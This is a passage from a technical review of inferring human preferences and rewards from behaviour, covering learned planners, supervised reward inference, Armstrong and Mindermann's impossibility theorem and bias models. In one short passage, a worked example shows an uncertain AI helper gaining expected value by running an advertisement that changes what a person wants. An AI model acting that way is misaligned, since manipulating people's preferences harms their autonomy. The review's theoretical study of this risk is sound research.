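| Network trained to be noisily rational | 75% | 85% | 80% |
| Planner learned, some rewards known | 87% | 92% | 90% |
| Planner learned, no rewards known | 87% | 86% | 86% |
| Exact planner, no network | 96% | 48% | 72% |

Each of the two fixed assumptions did badly where it was wrong. The learned planners did about as well as the better assumption, without being told which one it was. When some rewards were known, learning sometimes did much better. With the noisy naive discounter, for example, it earned 98.5 per cent, compared with 77.3 per cent for the noisily rational network.

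Using a network in place of the exact planner reduced performance. When the demonstrator was perfect, inference through exact planning earned 98.1 per cent of the maximum, while the planner learned from known rewards earned 86.9 per cent. Shah and colleagues concluded that this loss was much larger than the benefit of learning, and that for the foreseeable future observers would need some middle ground between flexible learning and known biases.

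That conclusion fits the demonstrators without noise, for whom learning did no better than assuming perfect planning. The exact planner did best on them, although it modelled none of their biases. On the noisy demonstrators, learning did better than assuming perfect planning. The exact planner did about as badly there as the network trained to plan perfectly, presumably because it too left little room for mistakes. The comparison lacks an exact planner that allowed for the right amount of noise, which would have been a fairer test of learning.

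The scoring is also lenient. Shah and colleagues point out that an agent can do nearly as well as possible by finding the best square and staying there. A biased demonstrator who eventually reaches that square reveals it, and the observer can then be wrong about the other six squares with little loss in score.

A planner and a reward function learned from behaviour alone can both be wrong in ways that cancel out in their predictions. When Shah and colleagues trained the two together without starting from a perfect planner, acting on the inferred rewards earned only 2.6 per cent of the maximum. Yet this version best predicted what demonstrators would do after the walls moved. It correctly predicted 72 per cent of the perfect demonstrator's actions, while the exact planner, with nearly faultless rewards, predicted 26 per cent. High accuracy is difficult because many squares have several equally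 good moves.

### From behaviour straight to rewards

If the trouble lies in fitting a planner and then inverting it, an observer with enough known rewards could skip the planner. Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues (2025), in *Supervised Reward Inference*, train a network that takes behaviour as its input and gives rewards as its output. The training data consist of many tasks, each with some recorded behaviour and a set of states labelled with their true rewards. The labelled states need not be ones the demonstrator visited. One part of the network condenses the behaviour $B$ into a summary $\psi(B)$, and another predicts the reward of any state $s$ from that summary. Training minimises the average of

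$$\big(g(s,\psi(B))-R(s)\big)^2.$$

The prediction that minimizes expected squared error is the average reward across tasks in which people behaved this way. In the snack example, suppose the training data covered thousands of diners, half of them shortsighted, and the meal was worth 2 as often as it was worth 10. Among diners who took the snack, the meal would be worth 10 about 35 per cent of the time, so the network would learn to predict $0.35\times10+0.65\times2=4.8$. This equals the mean of the undecided observer's posterior, although the network has no explicit variable for the horizon. If every diner in the data had been farsighted, the network would have learned to predict about 2. The training population takes the place of the prior $P(z)$ that earlier observers had to choose.

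Schwarzer and colleagues prove that this works in general. As the number of tasks grows, the predicted rewards converge to the posterior mean, and planning to maximise them becomes as good as the observed behaviour allows. The proof requires a network flexible enough to represent the answer, training that finds the global optimum, and labelled states that cover everywhere the agent might go. Most importantly, the behaviour the network is applied to must come from the same distribution as the behaviour it was trained on, so a network trained on shortsighted diners would infer the wrong rewards for farsighted ones.

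The experiments used a simulated robot arm, usually with 1,280 training tasks, 100 demonstrations for each and 10,000 labelled states. Some of the demonstrations were designed not to accomplish the task. In one set, the arm drew circles around the mirror image of its goal. In another, the arm was supposed to carry an object to a target, but it only reached towards the target and never touched the object. The network inferred rewards from these reaching gestures, and a policy trained on those rewards scored 0.82, where 0 means the object stays as far from the target as it began and 1 means it is there throughout. A policy trained on the true rewards scored 0.90. Standard imitation methods were a weak comparison, because they assume competent demonstrators and had no labelled tasks to learn from, and they scored 0 or less.

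Shah and colleagues' grids provide a better comparison. On these grids, supervised reward inference came close to the maximum for every kind of demonstrator and matched or beat the planner learned from known rewards in all twelve cases, with a similar amount of data. Schwarzer and colleagues suggest that supervised reward inference does better because it never has to learn a planner and invert it. The loss that Shah and colleagues found in 2019 therefore came from their learning method rather than from learning from data in general.

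However, the method still needs many labels, which are expensive to collect. When the training data was cut to 80 tasks with 100 labelled states each, the score for carrying an object after demonstrations that circled the mirrored goal fell from 0.78 to 0.02. Where labels were sparse, the network sometimes gave high rewards to states that should have had none, and the policies trained on those rewards exploited the errors. The method also doesn't identify a person's limits, so it is more useful for building an assistant than for studying human psychology.

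### Models that predict human choices

The largest learned models of human behaviour now come from psychology. In 2025, Binz, Akata and colleagues introduced Centaur in *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*. They took a language model and trained it further on 10.7 million choices by about 60,000 people in 160 experiments, all written out as text. For participants outside the training data, Centaur predicted choices better than specialised cognitive models in all but one experiment. It gave the choices participants made a geometric mean probability of about 64 per cent, compared with 57 per cent for the specialised models.

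Centaur also reproduces some differences between people. In one task, players pick a spaceship, land on a planet and ask an alien for treasure. Some players repeat choices that led to treasure, while others work out which planet each ship tends to reach. Binz and colleagues found the same mix of strategies in simulated runs of Centaur.

A model like this could supply the factor $P(a\mid s,R)$ in Bayesian inference. The observer would describe the situation once for each candidate reward function, read off the probability of the observed choice and apply Bayes' theorem, without having to list any biases. Nobody appears to have published such a use of Centaur, but researchers have tried the idea with ordinary language models. For example, *Towards Machine Theory of Mind with Large Language Model-Augmented Inverse Planning* (2025) infers an agent's taste in restaurants, and *Structured LLM Reasoning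 for Zero-Shot Human--Robot Coordination Under Hidden Goals* (2026) infers a human partner's building plan. These tasks have few candidate goals, and the methods use the language model's guesses about what people would do instead of a model fitted to people's recorded choices.

Critics object that Centaur has no account of how people think. *Not Even Wrong* (2025) calls it a model of behaviour without cognition, and *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) points out that it has no explicit mechanism for planning ahead in the spaceship task. This may not matter to an observer who only needs probabilities for Bayes' theorem. A greater concern is that the probabilities must stay accurate for rewards unlike any in the training data. Centaur learned mostly from laboratory tasks, many of which state what each outcome pays. How people respond to an offer of 4 points may be a poor guide to how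 they pursue a career. Binz and colleagues also acknowledge that their data neglect individual differences, such as age and personality, and come largely from Western, educated populations.

The best evidence that predicting people helps to infer their goals comes from a much smaller model. In *AssistanceZero*, Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) built an assistant for the building game Minecraft that has to infer which of more than $10^{400}$ possible houses a player is building. To learn how people build, they recorded five people in 18 sessions, each with a blueprint of an assigned house on the screen, so the goal was known. The table shows how several human models compared. A lower prediction error is better.

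| Human model | Prediction error for people building alone | House complete after 20 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Approximately noisily rational | 12.23 | 100% |
| Stronger planner (AlphaZero) | 6.85 | 100% |
| Imitation of the recorded players | 1.89 | 71% |
| Imitation combined with planning | 1.98 | 91% |
| Real players | – | 95% |

Imitation predicted individual actions best, but its small errors accumulated and it left houses unfinished. The combined model predicted slightly less well but built at a pace closer to a human's. Assistants trained with combined models also did best overall when Laidlaw and colleagues tested them with the other human models. The assistant they chose built about 26 per cent of the house and cut the simulated player's actions from 245 to 179.

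Real players also needed significantly fewer actions with this assistant than when they built alone. They rated its helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5, compared with 1.7 for an assistant trained to imitate a human helper and 4.0 for an expert human. No real player tried assistants based on the other human models, so the ranking of those models comes from simulation. Still, a human model learned from people with known goals helped an assistant infer new goals, and it worked best with some assumed rationality built in, which is close to the middle ground Shah and colleagues recommended.

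### Where the reward labels come from

Trustworthy labels are hardest to find for the preferences that matter most. A simulator provides the true reward of every state, but its demonstrators are usually programs. Schwarzer and colleagues leave open how to estimate labels from people's annotations, preferences or facial expressions. Each of these is a form of behaviour, so an observer needs some human model to interpret it.

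Assigning a goal to real people avoids this problem only if they want what the experimenter tells them to want. Suppose an experimenter offers a token worth 4 points nearby and one worth 10 points further away, and all the participants are farsighted but dislike the longer walk as much as losing 7 points. The distant token is then worth only 3 points to them, and with $\beta=1$ they take the nearby one 73 per cent of the time. An observer who assumes that the distant token is worth 10 points to them, and that everyone is either farsighted or shortsighted, can fit these choices perfectly by concluding that about 74 per cent of the participants are shortsighted.

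The error causes harm later, when one of these people passes up the distant meal for the snack. The observer attributes the choice mainly to shortsightedness and estimates that the meal is worth about 5.5 to them. Since the snack is worth 4, an assistant using this estimate would take them to the meal. But if they dislike this walk as much as the other, the trip is worth about $-1.5$ to them, so they were right to choose the snack.

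Another source of labels is questions with a correct answer. Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, use a language model to estimate the probability $D$ that a rater's preference between two answers reflects a cognitive bias. They then set the rationality parameter for that comparison to

$$\beta=\frac{1}{1+e^{-k(c-D)}},$$

where $c$ is a threshold and $k$ sets how sharply $\beta$ falls around it. A suspect comparison therefore counts for less. In their main tests, simulated raters preferred the biased answer three times out of four. If the comparisons are otherwise identical, the correct answer ends up with the higher reward whenever its $\beta$ is more than three times that of the biased answer. Horter and colleagues report that models trained this way chose unbiased answers more often than models trained without the adjustment.

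Here logic or statistics determines what a careful person would answer, but there is no comparable standard for whether someone should prefer the café to the donut shop. A language model that labels choosing the donut shop a lapse is therefore judging what the person values. The method also still needs a list of biases, since Horter and colleagues corrected their bias detector with 20 labelled examples of each type of bias.

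The observer can also ask people directly. In *From Weights to Words*, Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas (2026) have a language model suggest reasons for choosing each option in a set of films or moral dilemmas, and condense those reasons into ten dimensions, such as emotional depth. An otherwise standard noisily rational model then infers how much each person cares about each dimension, and the person can correct its conclusions in plain language. In two experiments, with 450 and 449 people, restricting the model to these dimensions improved its predictions of later choices, and people's corrections could improve the predictions further. Participants also preferred the resulting descriptions of their tastes.

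This is useful evidence about the features people attend to, but neither measure tests the inferred rewards against known ones. A model can predict better by capturing a habit, as the grid experiments showed in an extreme form. People may also approve a description because it flatters them. Someone who eats at the donut chain twice a week might sincerely confirm that they value healthy food, and the observer would still have to decide whether their answer or their behavior is better evidence of what they value.

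## The case that behaviour alone cannot separate preferences from limits

Deciding whether to trust a person's answers or their other behaviour is one case of a general difficulty. Armstrong and Mindermann prove that even knowing what a person would do in every possible situation is not enough to work out what the person wants.

### Any reward fits any behaviour

Armstrong and Mindermann make the observer's task as easy as they can by assuming that the observer knows the environment and the person's complete policy $\pi$, which picks a single action in each state. More watching would add nothing, since the observer can already predict every action. The observer must still split the policy into a planner $p$ and a reward function $R$ such that $p(R)=\pi$.

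Their theorem is that for every policy and every reward function, some planner turns that reward function into that policy. To prove it, let $p_\pi$ be the planner that ignores its input and always returns $\pi$, so that $p_\pi(R)=\pi$ for every $R$. The observer therefore cannot rule out any reward function without first ruling out some planners.

Bayesian inference does not solve this problem, because the observer still has to choose a prior over planners, just as the observer of the snack had to choose $P(z)$. Armstrong and Mindermann compare this to David Hume's argument that nobody can derive what ought to be from what is.

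Take a diner with a simple policy. When the meal is a walk away, the diner takes the snack, and when the meal is on the next table, the diner takes the meal. The natural explanation is a shortsighted person who values the snack at 4 and the meal at 10. Armstrong and Mindermann give three recipes that fit any policy, and here they produce these explanations:

- The indifferent planner $p_\pi$ with a reward of zero everywhere. The diner wants nothing and simply behaves this way.
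- The greedy planner, which takes the action with the highest immediate reward, with a reward of 1 for whatever the diner does and 0 for anything else. The diner wants to do exactly what they do, and never makes a mistake.
- The anti-greedy planner, which takes the action with the lowest immediate reward, with a reward of −1 for whatever the diner does. The diner hates every choice they make.

| Explanation | Snack, meal far | Meal, meal far | Snack, meal near | Meal, meal near | What a helper should serve |
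|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortsighted | 4 | 10 | 4 | 10 | Always the meal |
| Indifferent | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | Anything |
| Greedy | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | Whatever the diner takes already |
| Anti-greedy | −1 | 0 | 0 | −1 | Whatever the diner refuses |

The last three are called degenerate because they fit perfectly but explain nothing. Nobody would believe them, but we have to reject them using general knowledge about people, because all four rows fit the diner's behaviour equally well.

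### What a helper stands to lose

A helper that picks the wrong row could do a lot of damage. Armstrong and Mindermann quantify this using a result from *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017), which studies robots with unreliable reward signals. For example, water might short-circuit a house robot's reward sensor, so that the robot gets the maximum reading whenever it stands in the shower. If any kind of corruption is possible, the robot cannot tell whether showers are good or the sensor is broken. A helper that watches a person of unknown rationality has the same problem.

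Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1 and the helper acts for $t$ steps. Let $G_R(h)$ be the total reward that the helper's policy $h$ collects under $R$. Now pair $R$ with its mirror image, $\bar R=1-R$. Whatever the helper does,

$$G_R(h)+G_{\bar R}(h)=t.$$

Let $M$ and $m$ be the most and the least that any policy could collect under $R$. Then the most that any policy could collect under $\bar R$ is $t-m$. The helper's regret, its shortfall from the best policy, is $M-G_R(h)$ if the true reward is $R$ and $G_R(h)-m$ if it is $\bar R$. These add up to $M-m$, so at least one of them is at least $(M-m)/2$. Choosing the $R$ with the widest gap between $M$ and $m$ gives the theorem that every policy risks at least half of the largest possible regret.

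For example, a helper serves either soup or curry on each of ten days to someone who gets 1 point from one dish and 0 from the other. Serving each dish five times loses 5 points whichever dish the person likes, and any other split loses more if the person likes the dish served less often. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) illustrates a similar theorem with two states, where the best an agent can do is alternate between them, losing half of the attainable value.

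This is a worst case over every possible reward function, including absurd ones, so a helper with even rough knowledge of people could do much better on average. Everitt and colleagues call their result unsurprising and treat it as a reason to state exactly how the observed signal relates to the true reward. All their positive results assume that the designers can guarantee that some states are free of corruption, and also assume that only a limited number of the others are corrupt.

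An observer of people could assume something similar. Suppose a person chooses between the café and the donut shop in seven different settings, and picks the café in four of them. If the person has one preference throughout and chooses wrongly in at most three settings, they must prefer the café. If four mistakes are possible, the choices are consistent with either preference. The conclusion therefore depends on the limit on mistakes, which the observer cannot infer from the seven choices.

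### Why simplicity does not settle it

When many theories fit the same data, scientists usually prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann's more surprising claim is that this preference, Occam's razor, does not solve the problem. They measure an object's complexity by its Kolmogorov complexity $K$, the length of the shortest computer program that produces it.

Any pair that fits the policy also contains a recipe for the policy, which is to apply the planner to the reward. So the policy can be at most slightly more complex than the pair:

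$$K(\pi)\le K(p,R)+a,$$

where $a$ is the length of the instruction "apply $p$ to $R$". In the other direction, a short program turns the policy into a degenerate pair, for instance by wrapping it in a planner that ignores its input and adding a reward of zero:

$$K(p_\pi,0)\le K(\pi)+b.$$

The indifferent pair is therefore at most $a+b$ bits longer than any other pair that fits, including the correct one. The same reasoning applies to the greedy and anti-greedy pairs.

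This half of the argument is solid but leaves a gap. The standard simplicity prior halves an explanation's probability for each extra bit, so if $a+b$ came to 20 bits, the correct pair could still be about a million times as probable as the degenerate one. Physics has a similar gap, since one could replace the laws of nature with a starting condition that lists every later event, but few people conclude that simplicity is useless there. To close the gap, Armstrong and Mindermann need to show that the correct pair is well above the minimum complexity. They only conjecture this, and give three arguments for it.

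One argument is that any reasonable account of a person must include a lot of detail about biases. In one cited experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers changed how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. This shows that the correct pair of planner and reward function is complex, but not that it is more complex than the policy, because the policy already contains all of that detail.

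Their better argument is that the correct pair must also specify which parts of the behaviour are mistakes. The policy shows that both irrelevant digits and better chocolate raise a person's offer, but not that only the effect of the digits is a bias. If people's judgements about which effects are biases follow no short rule, the correct pair needs extra bits to list them. The third argument, that philosophers and economists have long failed to find such a rule, is weak evidence, since they may have failed for other reasons.

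One rival explanation needs no conjecture. For any planner $p$, define $-p$ as the planner that does with each reward function what $p$ does with its negative. Then

$$(-p)(-R)=p(R)=\pi.$$

So whenever a sensible pair of planner and reward fits the behaviour, a pair with exactly the opposite reward fits too. The two differ in length only by the instruction to flip both signs. Even a difference of ten bits would favour the shorter pair by a factor of about 1,000, but which pair is shorter depends on the programming language. A language whose basic search command finds the largest value makes planners that maximise shorter than planners that minimise, and one whose command finds the smallest value does the reverse. The observer's conclusion about what the person wants would then depend on the choice of language.

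The argument also depends on the choice of language. Someone could design a language in which the correct pair has the one-character program "0" and everything else requires an extremely long program. Armstrong and Mindermann exclude such languages by requiring that basic operations, such as applying a planner or flipping a sign, have short programs. In ordinary prediction, the choice of language matters less as data accumulate, because wrong theories eventually make wrong predictions. Here every pair makes the same predictions, so more data never reduces the initial bias.

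Other measures of simplicity have similar problems. Counting running time as well as length does not penalise the indifferent pair, which runs as fast as the policy itself. Requiring the planner and the reward to be about equally complex would exclude all three degenerate pairs, but it would allow mixtures, such as a person who is indifferent in half of all situations and greedy in the rest.

### Perfect prediction is not enough

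The AI researcher Paul Christiano made the informal case in *The easy goal inference problem is still hard* (2015). His "easy" problem gives the observer unlimited computing power and a table of what a person would do after any sequence of observations. The observer must find any reasonable approximation to what the person wants. Christiano considered this problem wide open.

He argues that a perfectly accurate model of a person only allows a machine to imitate that person. To do better, the machine needs a model of the person's mistakes to determine which parts of the behaviour to keep and which to discard. In his words, this error model "isn't an afterthought — it's the main affair". Researchers normally choose between models by how well they predict behaviour, but this test cannot distinguish between two models that make the same predictions but classify different parts of the behaviour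 as mistakes.

Christiano makes an exception for narrow tasks, such as driving somewhere, where people are nearly rational and a crude error model is good enough. He doubts that the same holds for designing a city or running a company. He also suspects that cognitive science will not solve the general problem, and may instead show that the question was never well defined. If one asks what the brain is optimised for, the most likely principled answer is reproductive success, which nobody wants a helper to pursue.

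The error model also determines whether a helper is serving people or manipulating them. Suppose an advertisement makes someone start buying trinkets. They may now want trinkets, or their preferences may be unchanged and the advertisement has overridden their judgement. Both accounts predict the same purchases. Armstrong and Mindermann show that a helper who is unsure which is true may have a reason to run the advertisement. Say that leaving the person alone is worth 10 to them, and a life of trinkets is worth 9 by their original preferences but 100 if they have come to want trinkets. If there is a 2 per cent chance that the advertisement would change what they want, the expected value of running it is $0.02\times100+0.98\times9=10.82$, which is more than the 10 from leaving them alone.

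### Watching in many environments

Moving the meal closer helped the observer in the snack example, and enough experiments of this kind can resolve nearly all of the ordinary ambiguity in IRL. Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, separate two kinds of ambiguity. The first is the harmless choice of a scale and a zero point for the rewards. The second arises because a single environment may not offer the choices that would distinguish one set of rewards from another. For example, a mouse that always takes the shortest path to some cheese may also like a shiny object it passes on the way, and the experimenter can find out by moving the walls.

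Amin and Singh prove that an experimenter who can rearrange the environment at will needs few experiments. The experimenter first has the agent choose between pairs of states to find the best and the worst. For every other state, the agent then chooses between staying there and a gamble between the best and worst states. If the agent is indifferent when the gamble gives a 60 per cent chance of the best state, staying is worth 0.6 on a scale from 0 (worst) to 1 (best). Because a single experiment can test many states at once, 64 states would take about 19 experiments: six to find the best, six to find the worst, and seven to locate the other values to within 0.01.

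Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021) reach a similar result in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* for people who follow the soft choice rule with a known level of noise. In a single environment, the observer can assign any value to each state, and exactly one reward function will produce both those values and the observed policy, so the ambiguity is one free number per state. The observer can usually remove all of it except an added constant by observing two people with the same rewards but different discount factors, or by observing behaviour in two sufficiently different environments.

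Suppose a snack is worth 4, walking to a meal gives an unknown reward $w$, and the meal gives an unknown reward $m$ one step later. The observer infers that walking is 2 points better than the snack for a diner with $\gamma=0.9$, so $w+0.9m-4=2$. Many pairs satisfy this equation, including $m=5$ and $w=1.5$. For a second diner with $\gamma=0.5$, walking is 2 points worse, so $w+0.5m-4=-2$. Only $m=10$ and $w=-3$ satisfy both equations.

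The calculation relies on the observer being right about both planners. If the second diner is really as patient as the first, and has a snacking habit that acts like 4 extra points, then $m=5$ and $w=1.5$ could be the true values, but the observer would still report that the meal is worth 10. *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) likewise assumes that all the experts optimise one reward in the same known way.

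Observing a person in more environments cannot remove the ambiguity that Armstrong and Mindermann describe. Their theorem still applies, because one can treat the environment as part of the state and the person's behaviour in all environments as one large policy. Flipping the signs of both the planner and the reward leaves this policy unchanged, so the pair with the opposite reward fits the behaviour in every environment.

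New environments are still very useful to an observer who has narrowed down the possible planners. A diner who hates walking behaves like the shortsighted diner, taking the snack when the meal is far and the meal when it is near. Offering a free taxi separates them, because the diner who hates walking will accept it and the shortsighted one will still overlook the meal. But someone could insist that the shortsighted diner simply dislikes both walking and taxis. To rule this out, the observer has to assume something about rewards, and Amin and Singh assume that they stay the same in every environment.

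### The same problem in economics

Economists had found that people's choices may not reveal what they want, even when those people are perfectly rational. In Rawat and Rust's account, the observer has to use a person's choices to recover their rewards, their discount factor and their beliefs about what each action leads to. With ten states and two actions, the choices supply ten independent probabilities, but there are 201 unknowns: 20 rewards, 180 independent probabilities that make up the beliefs, and one discount factor.

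Different combinations of beliefs and rewards can lead to the same choice. Someone who values a restaurant's food at 10 and thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that it is open gets an expected value of 2 from going there. So does someone who values the food at 2 and is certain that it is open. Both people are sensible, which makes the impossibility result harder to dismiss as a product of bizarre planners.

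Economists respond by adding restrictions. The most common is rational expectations, the assumption that people's beliefs match the true probabilities, which the observer can estimate from data. Many studies also fix the discount factor in advance, although under rational expectations the observer can infer it if rewards meet certain restrictions. Even with beliefs and discounting settled, the observer must know the reward for one action in each state, usually an "anchor" action such as staying at home.

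A wrong anchor can distort the inferred rewards without worsening the model's fit. Suppose the observer sets the reward for staying at home to 0, but being at home is worth 3 points to the person when it rains. If each choice is a one-off, the observer will infer that restaurant food is worth 3 points less on wet days, and the model will still fit every choice perfectly.

Rawat and Rust note that some predictions are possible despite this ambiguity, such as how a person will respond to a voucher that adds a known amount to the reward for eating out. If the observer knows the person's beliefs, discount factor and noise, the reward functions that fit the old behaviour differ only by potential shaping. The shaping still cancels once the voucher is added, so all of these reward functions predict the same response. Predicting that response is much easier than saying whether the person is better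 off for using the voucher.

Researchers can also assume the reward and infer beliefs from behaviour. Rawat and Rust describe a study of professional tennis players in which the researchers treated the reward as known, 1 for winning a game and 0 for losing it. With some restrictions on the form of the beliefs, the researchers could infer what servers believe about where to aim.

### What further assumptions buy

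Armstrong and Mindermann do not conclude that inferring preferences is hopeless. They see a large space of possible assumptions between noisy rationality, which is too strong, and simplicity alone, which is too weak. An observer needs a normative assumption from that space, which they define as an assumption about rewards or planners that cannot be derived from observing behaviour. The next table shows how four candidate assumptions handle the degenerate explanations.

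| Assumption | Person wants nothing | Person wants exactly what they do | Person wants the opposite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same planner in every task | Usually still fits | Still fits | Still fits |
| Same planner, and some rewards known | Ruled out if goals vary | Ruled out | Ruled out |
| Behaviour close to optimal | Still fits | Still fits | Ruled out |
| Best use of limited computation | Ruled out if acting takes effort | Still fits | Ruled out |

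Assuming one planner for all tasks, as Shah and colleagues did when they learned planners from data, does little by itself to separate preferences from limits. A greedy planner can stay the same across tasks while the reward changes to match whatever the person does. The assumption rules out an indifferent planner only if the person behaves differently in two tasks with the same layout. Psychologists can test whether people plan consistently by comparing how far ahead someone looks in different tasks, provided that people adopt the goals they are assigned.

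Known rewards are much stronger evidence about how someone plans. A beginner who steers the boat left after agreeing to go left, and right after agreeing to go right, is neither ignoring their goal nor pursuing its opposite. If they take several unrewarded steps to get there, they are not greedy either. This reasoning assumes that the beginner wants to reach the agreed bank, which is a normative assumption but a very safe one. Applying the result to other trips also assumes that the beginner plans the same way on them, which is an empirical assumption and a riskier one.

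Assuming that people are near-optimal rules out the explanation that they want the opposite of what they do. It does not rule out a reward of zero or the explanation that they want exactly what they do. Both make any behaviour optimal, so by this standard they beat the true explanation of anyone who makes mistakes. The assumption becomes useful when the observer also restricts the rewards, for example by assuming that a meal is worth the same wherever it is. Suppose the observer knows that the snack is worth 4 and assumes that no mistake loses more than 2 points. When the diner passes up the meal, the observer can infer that it is worth at most 6. This is wrong for the shortsighted diner who values the meal at 10, because that diner's mistake loses 6 points. Near-optimality is a normative assumption, since measuring the loss from a mistake requires knowing what the person wants.

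Resource rationality is the idea that people make the best use of their limited time, memory and computation. It is attractive because experiments can measure some of these limits, such as how much people remember or how quickly they search. It also makes some planners implausible, since nobody would spend effort on finding the worst option. But the claim that people use these resources well is normative, because it requires a standard for good use. Resource rationality also does not rule out the greedy explanation, because a person who wants exactly what they do has no need to plan ahead.

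Armstrong and Mindermann are sceptical for another reason. Explaining biases as good uses of limited resources may require appealing to the environments in which people evolved. They think this would be extremely difficult in practice and would wrongly treat human goals as roughly the same as evolution's.

The remaining candidate is human judgement. People constantly judge others to be irrational, and they often agree with each other, as many of the judges of Alice's and Beth's walks did. Armstrong and Mindermann point out that their theorem applies to human observers too, so people who agree must share assumptions that go beyond simplicity and that they did not learn from observation. The theorem supports this conclusion only for observation of behaviour. People also know some of their own wants through introspection, and may assume that others resemble them. This could explain much of the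 agreement, but the assumption of resemblance is itself normative.

Shared judgement is the most promising source of normative assumptions because it could exclude every degenerate explanation at once, but people's judgements sometimes differ. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a study in which Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways. In another, people disagreed about which choices between gambles were rational, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument for one side. Researchers can establish empirically that people agree in a given case, but not that a helper should defer to them or which of them it should defer to.

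Looking inside a person can separate preferences from limits only if the observer knows what the parts of the person's reasoning represent. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine a poker player who holds a very strong hand and calls a bet from an unusually confident opponent. The player might want the money and expect to win, judging by the cards. Or the player might want to flatter the opponent by losing, and expect to lose because the opponent seems confident. The rewards are opposite, but the action is the same. An observer who could read the player's reasoning as a program could see whether it relied on the cards or the opponent's manner. But the observer would still need to know which part of the program represented the chance of winning, and the variables in a brain aren't labelled.

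## How far a wrong human model distorts inferred preferences

Since the brain has no labelled variables, observers usually judge a human model by how well it predicts behaviour. Christiano has warned, as did Steinhardt and Evans in 2017, that a model can predict behaviour well and still be wrong about the preferences and beliefs behind it.

Suppose a student studies on 88 per cent of evenings and watches television on the rest. With $\beta=1$, an observer who assumes that people care only about the evening itself infers that the student enjoys studying 2 points more than television. Another observer thinks the student enjoys studying 3 points less than television, but that each evening of study adds 5 points through a better exam result. Both make the same predictions before the exam, so another month of observations in that period would not show which is right. Once the exam is over, the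 first observer still predicts study on 88 per cent of evenings, while the second predicts it on 5 per cent.

Evans and Steinhardt worry that observers often have only short-term data of this kind for each person. Rohin Shah, who introduced their post, points out that this problem would not arise if the observer had the person's entire policy.

Few people doubt that a wrong human model can distort inferred preferences, but they disagree about how much. If small errors in the model cause only small errors in the inferred reward, assuming noisy rationality may be good enough for many purposes, and better psychological models will steadily improve on it. But if small errors in the model can cause large errors in the reward, even a carefully built model of a person's limits may lead to bad advice.

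### Biases as changes to one equation

Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, measured the damage with simulated people, because an experimenter can neither choose a real person's biases nor look up their true rewards. They started from the equation that a perfect planner solves,

$$V(s)=\max_a\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)\big[R(s,a,s')+\gamma V(s')\big],$$

where $V(s)$ is the value of being in state $s$. They then changed one part of it at a time to produce eight biases.

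| Part of the equation | Bias | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum over actions | Noise | An average that favours better actions replaces the maximum |
| Transition probabilities | Illusion of control | The person raises each probability to a power $n$, so likely outcomes seem more certain when $n>1$ |
| Transition probabilities | Optimism or pessimism | Good or bad outcomes seem more likely than they are |
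| Reward | Loss aversion | Large rewards count for less than their face value, and losses can count for more than gains |
| Sum of rewards | Focus on peaks | The best moment counts instead of the total |
| Discounting | Shortsightedness (three versions) | The person uses a lower $\gamma$, a fixed number of steps or hyperbolic discounting |

Chan and colleagues generated 20 random decision problems, each with ten states and two actions. Three of the states had rewards, each with four possible values, giving 64 possible reward functions. The observer watched up to 30 steps and applied Bayes' theorem exactly, so any errors came from the human model or from the behaviour itself. The score was the log loss, $-\ln p$, where $p$ is the observer's final probability for the true reward function, so lower scores are better.

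When a person had some other bias but the observer assumed noisy rationality, the observer often scored worse than if it had ignored the behaviour and kept its prior. In a small gridworld, for example, a person who could see only four steps ahead walked to a minor reward because the larger one was out of sight. The observer, assuming noisy rationality, inferred that the two rewards were nearly equal. The same mistake also made inference much worse in a simulated driving task.

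In the snack example, watching someone can leave an observer with a worse estimate of their preferences than not watching. The meal is worth 2 or 10 with equal probability, so an observer who keeps the prior has a log loss of $\ln2\approx0.69$. If the person is shortsighted, an observer who assumes they are noisily rational usually becomes almost certain that the meal is worth 2. This is right half the time, but the log loss is 5.9 when it is wrong and 2.9 on average.

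Most of that loss comes from overconfidence. With $\beta=0.1$ instead of 1, the average loss would be 0.72, hardly worse than keeping the prior. Chan and colleagues used $\beta=10$ in their comparison, which assumes that a person is about 22,000 times more likely to choose an action than one worth a point less. Their result is therefore good evidence against assuming that people are nearly perfect, but weaker evidence against assuming that they are very noisy.

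An observer may not need to get the bias exactly right. In many of the random problems, an observer who knew the type of bias but not its strength did much better than one who assumed noise. Even assuming the wrong kind of shortsightedness helped, such as a low $\gamma$ for someone who planned a fixed number of steps ahead. In the snack example with the meal four steps away, an observer who wrongly assumes that the shortsighted person discounts with $\gamma=0.8$ has an average loss of 0.76, close to the 0.69 of an observer with the correct model.

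### When a bias reveals more than rationality does

Chan and colleagues found that every bias except loss aversion had at least one strength at which a fully informed observer learned more from 30 steps of behaviour than from 30 steps by a rational person. They had expected perfectly rational people to be the easiest to learn from. Optimism helped most, followed by the "illusion of control" with $n=0.1$ and noise with $\beta=10$. (With $n=0.1$ the person has the opposite of an illusion of control, since outcomes seem more random to them than they are.) The comparison somewhat favours the biases because it uses the best of several strengths for each, and many other strengths made inference harder.

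Mutual information explains how a bias can help. It measures how much a person's complete policy reduces the observer's uncertainty about the reward:

$$I(R;\pi)=H(R)-H(R\mid\pi).$$

Here $H(R)$ is the uncertainty about the reward function before the observer sees the policy, and $H(R\mid\pi)is what remains afterwards. The difference is the mutual information, and no inference method can learn more than this on average. If many reward functions lead to the same best policy, a rational person behaves identically under all of them and the mutual information is low, whereas a biased person may behave differently under each.

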